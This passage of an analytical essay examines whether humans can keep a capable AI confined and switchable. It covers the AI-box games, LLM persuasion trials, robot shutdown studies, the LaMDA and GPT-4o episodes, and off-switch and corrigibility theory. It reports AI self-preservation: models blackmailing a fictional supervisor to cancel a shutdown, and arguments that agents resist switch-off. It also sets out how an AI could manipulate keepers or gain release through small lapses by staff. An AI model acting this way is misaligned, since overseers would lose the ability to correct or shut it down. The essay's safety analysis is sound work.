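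Yudkowsky's refusal to publish the conversations makes the experiments harder to judge. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), he explained that people would read a transcript and say the argument wouldn't have worked on them. He has a point, because a player who knows the keeper would choose arguments to suit that person. But without transcripts, nobody else can tell whether a keeper gave in for reasons that would also apply to a real AI. Yudkowsky has said only that he used no clever trick and did it "the hard way".

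Hal Finney, another member of the list, suggested keeping the conversation private but having other people question the keeper in public beforehand. Readers could then see how firmly the keeper believed that the AI must stay confined, which would make a later change of mind more impressive. Russell Wallace, who won as keeper against Yudkowsky, wrote afterwards that he had treated release as a serious question, but added, "at no point was I on the verge of doing it".

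Using a human in the AI's role probably makes the test too easy for the keeper. A superintelligence would be more persuasive, if persuasion improves with intelligence, and a real AI could have months to try and need to succeed only once. The rule against tricks also excludes the route Vinge described. The games are therefore good evidence that confident people can misjudge how well they can resist persuasion, but poor evidence about how a real confinement would end.

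### The escape from Clinton

Prisons provide evidence about keepers with real duties. On 6 June 2015, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility in Dannemora, New York, through holes they had cut in the back walls of their cells. Police shot Matt dead and recaptured Sweat after a 23-day search. State officials said nobody had escaped from the prison before, according to Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-Profile Escape*.

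The men escaped without persuading anyone to unlock a gate. Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape* reports that Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who ran a tailor shop in the prison, smuggled in hacksaw blades hidden in frozen hamburger meat. Prosecutors charged a guard, Gene Palmer, with smuggling in tools that she had supplied.

A year later the state's inspector general, Catherine Leahy Scott, published a 150-page report, which WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016) summarises. Mitchell flirted with the two inmates, pursued relationships with them and eventually supplied the tools for an escape. She openly ignored supervisors and defied security rules, and supervisors who could see this did not stop her. Officers at the front gate failed to screen employees, so she could bring in contraband.

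The escape also took time. On 21 March, 11 weeks before the men got out, officers searched Matt's cell, which was only about 48 square feet, and missed an 18½-by-14½-inch hole in the rear wall. The inspector general found that staff should have made more than 400 checks while Sweat was out of his cell, and that a single proper check would have foiled the escape.

Mitchell could not release anybody, so a rule keeping the keys from her would not have helped. The prisoners needed only tools and staff who didn't look closely. An AI could similarly benefit from an engineer who reuses a password, copies a file or dismisses an alert, none of which would feel like releasing it.

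The case is weaker evidence about the power of persuasion. By WAMC's account, Mitchell pursued the relationships herself, so it is hard to say how far the prisoners manipulated her. Investigators also found wider contraband smuggling by guards and other staff, according to Prison Legal News, and AP reported that the security lapses were longstanding. Officers were already neglecting hundreds of checks without being persuaded to. Because investigators studied Clinton only after the escape, the case shows how small favours can add up to an escape but not how often they do.

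### When a keeper has a good reason

A keeper might release an AI because it could cure a disease or stop an attack, and might be right to do so. But the keeper may not be able to tell from the conversation alone whether they are being tricked, since an honest AI and a manipulative one could make the same offer in the same words.

It helps to ask whether the appeal would have worked just as well if release had been a bad idea. A keeper who acts on the results of an independent drug trial is responding to a good reason, because they would have refused if the drug had failed. But fondness for the AI, or fear of it, could lead a keeper to open the door whether or not that was safe. In that case the AI has exploited a weakness, even if the release turns out well.

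An AI can manipulate someone without saying anything false. One reader of Tuxedage's account describes the choice as a comparison of two enormous sums, the expected results of releasing the AI and of keeping it in. The AI can mention only the benefits of release and the harms of confinement. Each statement may be true, but a keeper who counts nothing else will get the wrong totals. This tactic would work equally well whether or not release was wise.

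Regret is a less reliable sign of manipulation. The keeper who released Tuxedage apparently no longer stood by the decision when he thought about it later, and he described having gone through a long phase of wanting to let the AI out. His change of mind suggests the argument did not hold up on reflection. But people also regret sound decisions that turn out badly, and a thoroughly manipulated keeper might never regret letting the AI out.

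The size of the promised benefit is often the least useful thing to argue about. Suppose that releasing a trustworthy AI would save B lives, that releasing an untrustworthy one would cost L lives, and that the keeper thinks the AI is trustworthy with probability p. Release saves lives on average only if

p × B > (1 − p) × L

which means that p must be greater than L / (B + L). If a cure would save a million people and a hostile AI would kill all eight billion, the keeper must think the chance that the AI is untrustworthy is below about one in 8,000. A cure ten times as valuable would relax this only to about one in 800. The AI can make B sound larger by describing the cure well, but that doesn't raise p if an untrustworthy AI would describe it equally well.

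Keepers can change the calculation more by limiting L. If they could give the AI one tool for one hour, and be sure that the worst result was 100,000 deaths, p would need to be only about 9 per cent for the chance of saving a million people to justify the risk. It is hard to be sure, because in 2026 agents repeatedly used limited access to gain more. A keeper who grants a little access may therefore give the AI much more than intended.

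An offer of a cure is usually the easier case because keepers can take the formula and leave the AI where it is. Independent laboratories can then test the formula like any other drug. If the AI insists on release first, it should have to explain why the cure depends on that. Another reader of Tuxedage's account thought the bargain should end in deadlock, since the keeper could take the cure and refuse to open the door, while the AI could leave and ignore its promises. Even a working cure would be better evidence of the AI's skill than of its good intentions, because a patient manipulator would also be willing to provide one to gain trust.

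The decision is harder in an emergency. If an attack is spreading through hospital computers and the AI says it needs network access to stop the attack, people may die if the keepers wait. But a manipulator would invent the same urgency to prevent anyone from checking. The keepers can prepare by deciding in advance what kinds of emergency would justify what access, and by requiring confirmation from a source that the AI can't influence, such as the hospitals themselves.

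When there is no such hurry, the keeper can wait. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* would respond to many of a real AI's arguments by thinking about them overnight and asking other smart people about them. Yudkowsky's rules don't allow this, but a company could require it, along with the agreement of several keepers. A good argument should still be convincing the next day, so the delay would do little harm.

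A moral appeal should be treated the same way. If an AI says its confinement wrongs it, the claim could be true, and a keeper who takes it seriously isn't necessarily being manipulated. But a keeper who believes the claim can ask for an independent review or a pause, which would address the complaint without exposing everyone else to the risk of a release.

Keepers could instead refuse every request for release, whatever the reason. They would still be exposed to harmful advice and requests for small favours, and they would refuse even in the rare case where release was right. This policy is also incompatible with the plan that Yudkowsky originally objected to, which was to hold an AI until it convinced people that it was friendly. That plan requires keepers to be open to persuasion, so the AI could get out by being persuasive. Keepers would be safer if they based the decision on tests that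 the AI could not pass by talking.

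## What has been measured about AI influence on people

The AI-box games involved a few dozen volunteers, with a human playing the AI. Researchers have since run controlled trials with tens of thousands of people to test how well real AI models could change people's minds in conversation. These trials measure persuasion much more precisely than the games did, but none of the participants had a dangerous system to guard.

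### How far one conversation moves an opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured the effect as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

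Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8.3 points. Telling them to provide facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting the issue in moral terms, did worse than the simple instruction. Giving the models information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average. This is some evidence against the idea that an AI persuades its keeper by finding that person's particular weakness. However, these models had only a few facts about each person, and a system that talks to the same keeper for months would have far more.

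The trials also provide evidence on whether persuasive power keeps growing with intelligence. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. Training methods could matter more than size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also had a small model choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies each time it responded, which raised its effect from about six points to nine. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

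*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place.

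| Human persuaders | Average shift compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

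Whether participants felt that a persuader had lied had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. A keeper therefore can't rely on feeling deceived as a warning.

### Manipulative tactics

Most of these results concern persuasion in general, which includes giving people good reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) focuses on manipulation, defined as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's ability to reason. Its nine studies had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, who made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. A third of them read one-sided information cards. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering their choice. In one version the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as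 appeals to fear or guilt. In the other they left the method open but told it not to deceive anyone.

In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked for such tactics, and 8.8 per cent when they hadn't. The extra manipulation made no significant difference to participants' views on policy or their willingness to sign a petition. On other topics it helped on some measures, such as strengthening the beliefs people already held about an investment.

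Participants changed their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned other people or sowed doubt about the participants' surroundings. These are only correlations. A model may turn to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. Keepers still have reason to watch for more than emotional pressure, because in the study a model that argued calmly for a hidden goal often changed people's minds just as much.

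### From a changed opinion to an open door

An average shift of 14 points on a 100-point scale measures how far opinions moved, not the percentage of keepers who would release an AI. Someone whose support for release rose from 5 to 19 would still be firmly against it. Participants in the trials also had no duty to resist, no training and nothing to lose by changing their minds. But a few people may have moved much further than the average, and an AI may need to persuade only one such person. Among participants who initially opposed the policy under discussion, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

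Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether persuasion changed what people did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. Participants gave real money, but donating pennies to a well-known charity is very different from breaking a security rule.

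The effects faded with time. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2025 trials, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Fading matters a great deal in an election campaign but much less for confinement, because a keeper who is persuaded for only an afternoon can release a system that nobody can bring back. The figures also suggest that making a keeper wait overnight before acting helps mainly by leaving time for checks, since much of the effect would probably remain the next day.

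The trials may understate what a confined AI could do, because the conversations were short and participants had no history with the AI. They may also overstate it, because the participants were paid survey-takers who had agreed to talk and had no reason to stop early. The trials do show that current models can out-argue experts in written conversation. How much this raises the chance that keepers would release a confined AI depends on the keepers and the rules they work under.

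### Switching off a robot that objects

Some experiments have come closer to a keeper's decision by letting people switch off a machine that asked them not to. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that an experimenter secretly controlled from another room. At the end, a voice over a loudspeaker told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of them, the robot then begged them not to and said it was afraid.

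Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Some of the 13 felt sorry for the robot or didn't want to act against its will, but others were curious about what it would do next, worried about making a mistake, or pointed out that they had been given a choice.

Among those who did switch the robot off, people who had heard the plea hesitated for ten seconds on average, and the others for just under five. A friendly, joking robot was no more likely to be left on than a businesslike one. People hesitated longest, about 14 seconds, when a businesslike robot pleaded, perhaps because the emotion was unexpected.

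In an earlier experiment, all 38 people whose results were analysed switched the robot off. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, had people play a code-breaking game with iCat, a desktop robot with an expressive face. They told participants beforehand that switching it off would permanently erase its memory and personality. After eight minutes an experimenter told them to switch it off, and the robot begged to stay on. Its speech slowed as they turned the dial. They took 34.5 seconds on average to turn it all the way if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither.

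These times are rough because each group had only eight to 11 people. Even a result of none out of 38 is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 8 per cent. The two experiments also used different robots and different games. It may matter more for keepers that Bartneck's participants were told to switch the robot off, while Horstmann's were only allowed to. Horstmann and colleagues describe other studies in which everyone obeyed an instruction to give a robot the strongest electric shock or to smash a small one with a hammer.

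A company that expects its keepers to be reluctant to shut an AI down could therefore require them to do it under stated conditions, instead of leaving it to their discretion. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms already works this way. People who obey firm instructions to switch a machine off might also obey firm instructions to leave it on, so such a rule helps only if the AI hasn't influenced the people giving the instructions.

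### LaMDA's advocate and GPT-4o's users

In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, the company's chatbot system, was sentient. His job had been to test it for prejudice, for instance against particular religions, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). In one transcript, the chatbot said it was a person and was afraid of being turned off. Lemoine submitted his argument to Google with transcripts of nine conversations.

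*LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that Lemoine also hired a lawyer to defend the system's right to exist and spoke to a member of the House Judiciary Committee. Google put him on leave for breaching confidentiality. Lemoine disputed the account of the lawyer in an interview with *Wired*, summarised in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022). He said that LaMDA had asked him for a lawyer, that he had invited one to his house to talk to it, and that he was "just the catalyst". Google said there was plenty of evidence against LaMDA being sentient and none for it, and later confirmed to Engadget that it had dismissed him (*Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*).

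Lemoine had worked at Google for seven years and knew he was talking to a program, so technical knowledge doesn't reliably protect people from this kind of influence. His case doesn't show how common such a reaction is, because he was one engineer among an unknown number of testers. Google rejected his argument and kept control of the system, which shows that an institution can resist even when one of its employees is persuaded.

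On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI at first gave way, bringing the old model back as an option within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many people also objected to losing the choice. The posts come from people who felt strongly enough to write them, so these percentages don't describe ChatGPT's users in general.

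In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that it could switch conversations on sensitive or emotional subjects to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to adapt their work and preferred its warmth. By then, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

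The protest continued, and Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from the public app but had not shut it down entirely, since developers could still reach a version of it through the company's paid programming interface.

The protest helped delay the retirement by about six months. The delay did no obvious harm, because OpenAI was replacing a product and had not declared an emergency. Users might have reacted differently if the company had said the model was dangerous. But the people who changed OpenAI's decision were customers with no access to the off-switch, and the company had a commercial reason to listen to them.

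### Attachment without a plan

Neither case requires an AI that is trying to save itself. Users can become attached to a model simply because its developer trained it to be warm and helpful. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its retirement, and that this is a safety concern in itself.

Akbulut and colleagues use "manipulation" to mean something deliberate. One way to look for it is to check whether a system behaves differently depending on who has power over it. A model that comforts everybody in the same way is probably following its training. It would be better evidence of manipulation if the model were warmer to the engineer who controls the off-switch, or mentioned its fears only when a shutdown was close. Researchers could test this by giving copies of the same model conversations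 that differ only in what the model is told about the other person's job. LaMDA's reported fear of being turned off is weak evidence either way, because a model trained on human writing can produce such a statement without any plan.

If people have become attached to a harmless model, the company can warn them early and help them move to another. But if the model is cultivating that attachment, the company should restrict it while it investigates. The company might also encourage attachment on purpose, because attached customers keep paying. The company would then be the one manipulating people, and it would be making its own product harder to switch off.

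### The blackmail simulation

Threats are a different kind of influence, because they work even on a keeper who sees what is happening. In 2025 Anthropic used a fictional company to test whether models would make them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the set-up, in which the model could read invented emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In Anthropic's main version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the supervisor in 96 per cent of runs.

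That figure applies only to a scenario built to make blackmail tempting. The emails gave the model a reason to act, a secret to use and a deadline. A member of Anthropic's team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A scenario chosen because it is vivid can still reveal a real tendency, but it can't show how often models would behave this way in ordinary use.

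The test also did not show whether blackmail works, because the supervisor was fictional. A real supervisor might give in to protect his marriage, or might report the threat at once. Anyone else who heard of the threat would have a strong reason to shut the system down. Keepers can weaken such a threat further by keeping their private messages away from the system and ensuring that several people can shut it down.

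*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a replication in which models from several companies mostly did not repeat the behaviour. They clearly refused to leak files to a competitor in a related scenario. In the blackmail scenario they mostly refused or hedged, though some answers reached the length limit while the model was still deliberating. The paper concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios. Developers had known about the blackmail scenario for a year and could have trained against it, and a model might recognise it.

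Anthropic treated the result as a problem to fix. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of several faults the company found when it assessed Claude 4 during training. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four other kinds of misconduct in advanced models working as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. A model that stops making one well-known threat can still misbehave in situations its developers did not anticipate.

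### How many keepers, and what they may do

The simplest protection against a keeper who gives in is to require several keepers to agree. Suppose that an AI has a 0.3 chance of persuading any one keeper to release it. If three keepers must all agree, and each decides independently, the chance of release is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or 2.7 per cent. But if one argument sways all three alike, they either all agree or all refuse, and the chance stays at 30 per cent. The second and third keepers then add nothing.

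Real groups will usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the AI has an argument that affects all the keepers alike, and that otherwise they decide independently. The chance of release is then

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.027 = 0.082

which is three times the figure for fully independent keepers. Increasing the number of keepers to ten would bring it down only to about 6 per cent, because the shared argument would still work 30 per cent of the time. Past the first few, a company gains more by making keepers less alike than by adding more of them.

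The trials give some idea of how similarly different keepers would respond to an AI. The AI's advantage over human persuaders held on all ten issues that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026 and in nearly every group of participants, which suggests that the same kind of argument works on many kinds of people. The advantage was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India often responded differently from those in the UK and the US. In the Nao experiment, people with very negative attitudes to robots did not hesitate significantly longer when the robot objected. A mixed group that included well-informed sceptics would therefore probably be safer than three colleagues with the same training and hopes for the project. However, these experiments all tested people who decided alone, so they don't measure how a group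 would perform.

Repeated attempts weaken the rule too, so keepers who refuse a request should not have to hear it again every day.

The rule for shutdown should be the reverse of the rule for release, so that any one keeper can order it. If all three keepers had to agree, an AI with a 30 per cent chance of dissuading each of them independently would have about a 66 per cent chance of blocking the shutdown, because it would need to dissuade only one. If any one keeper can order the shutdown, the AI has to dissuade all three, and its chance falls to 2.7 per cent. This rule will cause more unnecessary shutdowns, but a shutdown is easy to reverse and a release may not be.

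Keeping the people who talk to the AI apart from those who can release it blocks direct appeals, but people without the power to release it can still pressure those who have it, as Lemoine and the users of GPT-4o show. Staff with that power should therefore treat a colleague's plea on the AI's behalf as a possible message from the AI, even if the colleague is sincere. Banning such pleas would go too far, because staff still need to hear reports of real mistreatment or danger. A better rule would send the pleas to someone who can investigate them but can't release the AI.

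Limiting contact has the most direct experimental support. Restricting the AI to short, slow messages reduced its effect on opinions by about 30 per cent. Replacing conversation with a single written message reduced persuasion by a similar amount. In the 2025 trials, conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word text. Keepers could therefore read a request for release as one short document, without discussing it with the AI. Neither limit makes the AI harmless, and the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater. Telling keepers that a message comes from an AI may not help much, because research so far has not found that such labels make messages less persuasive.

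Outside reviewers add the most independence if they have never talked to the system, earn nothing from it and can refuse a release. They should work from test results and records that the AI couldn't alter. This is hard to do, since even the outside investigators of OpenAI's July incident relied on one of the models involved. If the reviewers and the keepers all depend on the same AI-written summary, a misleading summary can sway all of them at once, and the calculated result returns to 0.3.

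## Whether an AI would leave its off-switch alone

Even a keeper whom nobody can persuade needs a switch that works. A capable AI might disable the switch, copy itself to another server, or hide the behaviour that would make somebody want to use it. It is tempting to reply that a machine won't fear death unless somebody builds the fear in. But the usual argument for expecting resistance doesn't depend on fear:

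1. The AI acts to achieve some goal.
2. It can achieve more of that goal if it keeps running.
3. It understands this and can affect whether people switch it off.
4. Nothing else it cares about outweighs what it would gain.
5. Therefore it will try to keep running.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, summarizes the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Self-preservation is then an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else. This requires only that the agent act as if it cared about or wanted something. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes Stephen Omohundro's 2008 example of a chess-playing robot that, unless its designers take special care, will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself because these actions serve its goal of playing chess.

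The second and fourth premises won't hold for every system. An AI that has to answer one question gains nothing by continuing to run afterwards. An AI that also cares about obeying people may prefer to stop. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make the argument more general by proving that in many environments where an agent could face shutdown, most reward functions (rules for scoring what happens) make it best for the agent to keep a range of options open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that knowing how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about how it will behave with the values it has. Similarly, the fact that most random lists of ingredients would make a bad meal is no reason to expect a bad meal in a restaurant.

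The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also studied agents with randomly chosen desires. By Clark's account, Gallow found some tendency to keep options open, but thought we should give no better than even odds that such an agent would promote its own survival. Clark replies that we don't need statistics when a goal takes time, because an agent that stops early achieves less of it. This argument gives the AI a reason to resist being switched off, but doesn't establish how strong that reason is or how often it would prevail.

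### What a corrigible AI would do

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues described a system that would not resist, and called it corrigible. As Thorstad lists their conditions, such a system would:

1. tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tend to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break;
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

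Without the second condition, an AI could obey every order to shut down while talking its keepers out of ever giving one. The fourth condition matters for systems that write software, since an AI could accept its own shutdown after building a successor that wouldn't accept shutdown.

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) sets a narrower target of a powerful agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The competence requirement rules out trivial solutions, such as a machine that does nothing. An agent that wanted to be shut down might misbehave until somebody pressed the button, though some researchers have proposed designing AI to seek shutdown.

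### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether an AI could have a reason of its own to leave the switch alone. In their model, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know U. The human knows U but can't write her preferences down in advance. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing the switch, for a payoff of U.
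- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and let E stand for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. If the robot waits, it expects E[π(U)U]. If it doesn't, it can choose the better of acting and switching itself off, which is worth max(E[U], 0). Its incentive to defer is the difference:

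Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A rational human would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The gain from waiting, Δ, is 8 − 4 = 4, so the robot does better by leaving the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative with a rational human, and that it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

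Real keepers make mistakes. Let q be the probability that the human wrongly allows a bad action, and r the probability that she wrongly stops a good one. (These two symbols are an addition here, for illustration. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a general treatment with separate error rates for good and bad actions.) Waiting is now worth 8(1 − r) − 4q, so

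Δ = 4 − 4q − 8r

| Keeper | q | r | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Allows everything, having been fully persuaded | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops half of the good actions | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 1 | −4 |

When Δ is negative, the robot estimates that it would serve the human better by getting round the switch. A keeper who refuses everything therefore gives even a well-meaning robot a reason to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a milder example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off-switch, because only the car can work out what it should do. A system far more capable than its keepers might likewise judge them unfit to have an off-switch.

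Deferring to a fully persuaded keeper achieves nothing, because she allows whatever the robot would have done anyway. In the game the robot has no reason to persuade her like this, since it shares the human's payoffs and loses 20 whenever she allows a bad action. An AI with a different goal might want such a keeper. It could leave the switch intact, wait for permission every time and always get it, so the switch would pass inspection but no longer protect anyone.

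Clark argues that even a benevolent goal may not remove this temptation. An AI that wanted to maximise humanity's total welfare would not kill people, but it might still gain by managing the few who could overrule it, and any harm to them would barely change a total taken over billions. The argument applies only to an AI that regards its goal as settled and sees no value in correction. Clark accepts that, under the game's assumptions, an AI unsure of its goal would prefer to defer.

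### Confident robots and keepers who know less

The robot's incentive to defer shrinks as it becomes more certain. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the example of a digital assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 40.5, because there is a 90 per cent chance that she will approve a booking worth 45 on average.

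Rob gains only half a point by asking, so a small chance of a wrong answer is enough to cancel the gain. Alice might lie or deceive herself about what she wants, or Rob might mishear her. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better by booking without asking. The more confident Rob is, the less error it will tolerate. The robot in the earlier example could tolerate far more, because it thought there was a one-in-five chance of serious harm.

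Neth also doubts that every AI would value what it could learn by asking. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average. His proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may reasonably refuse information that could mislead it. No realistic system has enough computation to update perfectly in every case, and a sensible AI would know that it might make mistakes.

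Neth agrees that Rob is rational by its own lights if it ignores a refusal it has good grounds to think is mistaken. But whether anyone else should be happy with this depends on Rob's initial beliefs about what Alice wants. The off-switch game was attractive because the robot would ask, so designers wouldn't need to specify human preferences correctly. If it asks only when its initial beliefs are suitable, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard. Neth thinks the remaining failures matter even if they are rare, because an AI might do something irreversible. He borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky permanently orange.

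Private information causes a different problem, even when the human is perfectly rational and the AI wants exactly what she wants. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI helping somebody delete files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the AI knows which of the two its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is always worth 0.

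| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks her before running the code. She should refuse if she has version 1.0, because agreeing would lose her 1 on average, and agree if she has version 2.0, because she would gain 2 on average. Her average over all four cases is then 1. If the AI instead runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the results are +3, −1, 0 and +5, an average of 1.75. This is the best available policy, so the AI bypasses her half the time for her own benefit.

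She could do better if the AI told her which code it had. She would then run it only when it matched her system, for an average of 2, and the AI could safely leave every decision to her. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the AI can communicate everything it has observed. But letting the two exchange only a little information, or just giving the human more, can make the AI defer less. If the AI knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. An advanced AI might see far more than it could explain to a person in the time available, so she would have to trust its summary. The first condition for a corrigible AI therefore depends partly on the second, which concerns deception.

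### Thornley's theorems and his remedy

Thornley's model drops the assumption that the AI is trying to please anyone. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it. His first theorem is that an agent which prefers what would happen if the button stayed unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and one with the opposite preference will try to cause it. Most of the theorem's six conditions are ordinary requirements of consistency, such as that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and prefers a better chance of what it wants. A more disputable condition is that the agent has no preference about tampering with the button apart from its effects.

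The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley argues that a useful agent will usually have one. For example, an agent might discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer when the run length is the same. Pairing each possible short run with each possible long run gives 36 comparisons. If the agent's preferences are consistent and it can rank any two outcomes, it can be indifferent in at most six of these, so in at least 30 it has a reason to want the button pressed or left alone.

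Patience makes the problem worse, because the further ahead an agent plans, the more it will give up to avoid being shut down. Any useful agent should be willing to give up finding 50 facts now to find 101 later. Thornley shows that such an agent would also give up the 50 facts to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from finding the 101. It could put the effort that would have found the 50 facts into keeping itself running.

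*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a remedy that gives up the assumption that the agent can rank any two outcomes. Someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee will take the coffee if it comes with a biscuit, but someone who can't decide between becoming a lawyer or a musician usually won't be swayed by an extra £100 on either side. Thornley would train agents to have this second kind of gap between any two runs of different lengths. The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts by noon to four by noon. But it would have no preference between five by noon and a hundred by midnight, so it would have no reason to give anything up for the extra hours. Thornley proves that, together with some other conditions, this leads an agent to pursue its goal while ignoring how likely it is to be shut down at any particular time.

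Cullen, Garland and colleagues train agents this way in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), reducing the reward whenever an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agent learns to choose between lengths at random while still doing as well as it can within each. Thorstad reports that the trained agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures in simple grid games, where they collect coins and can delay the end of the game.

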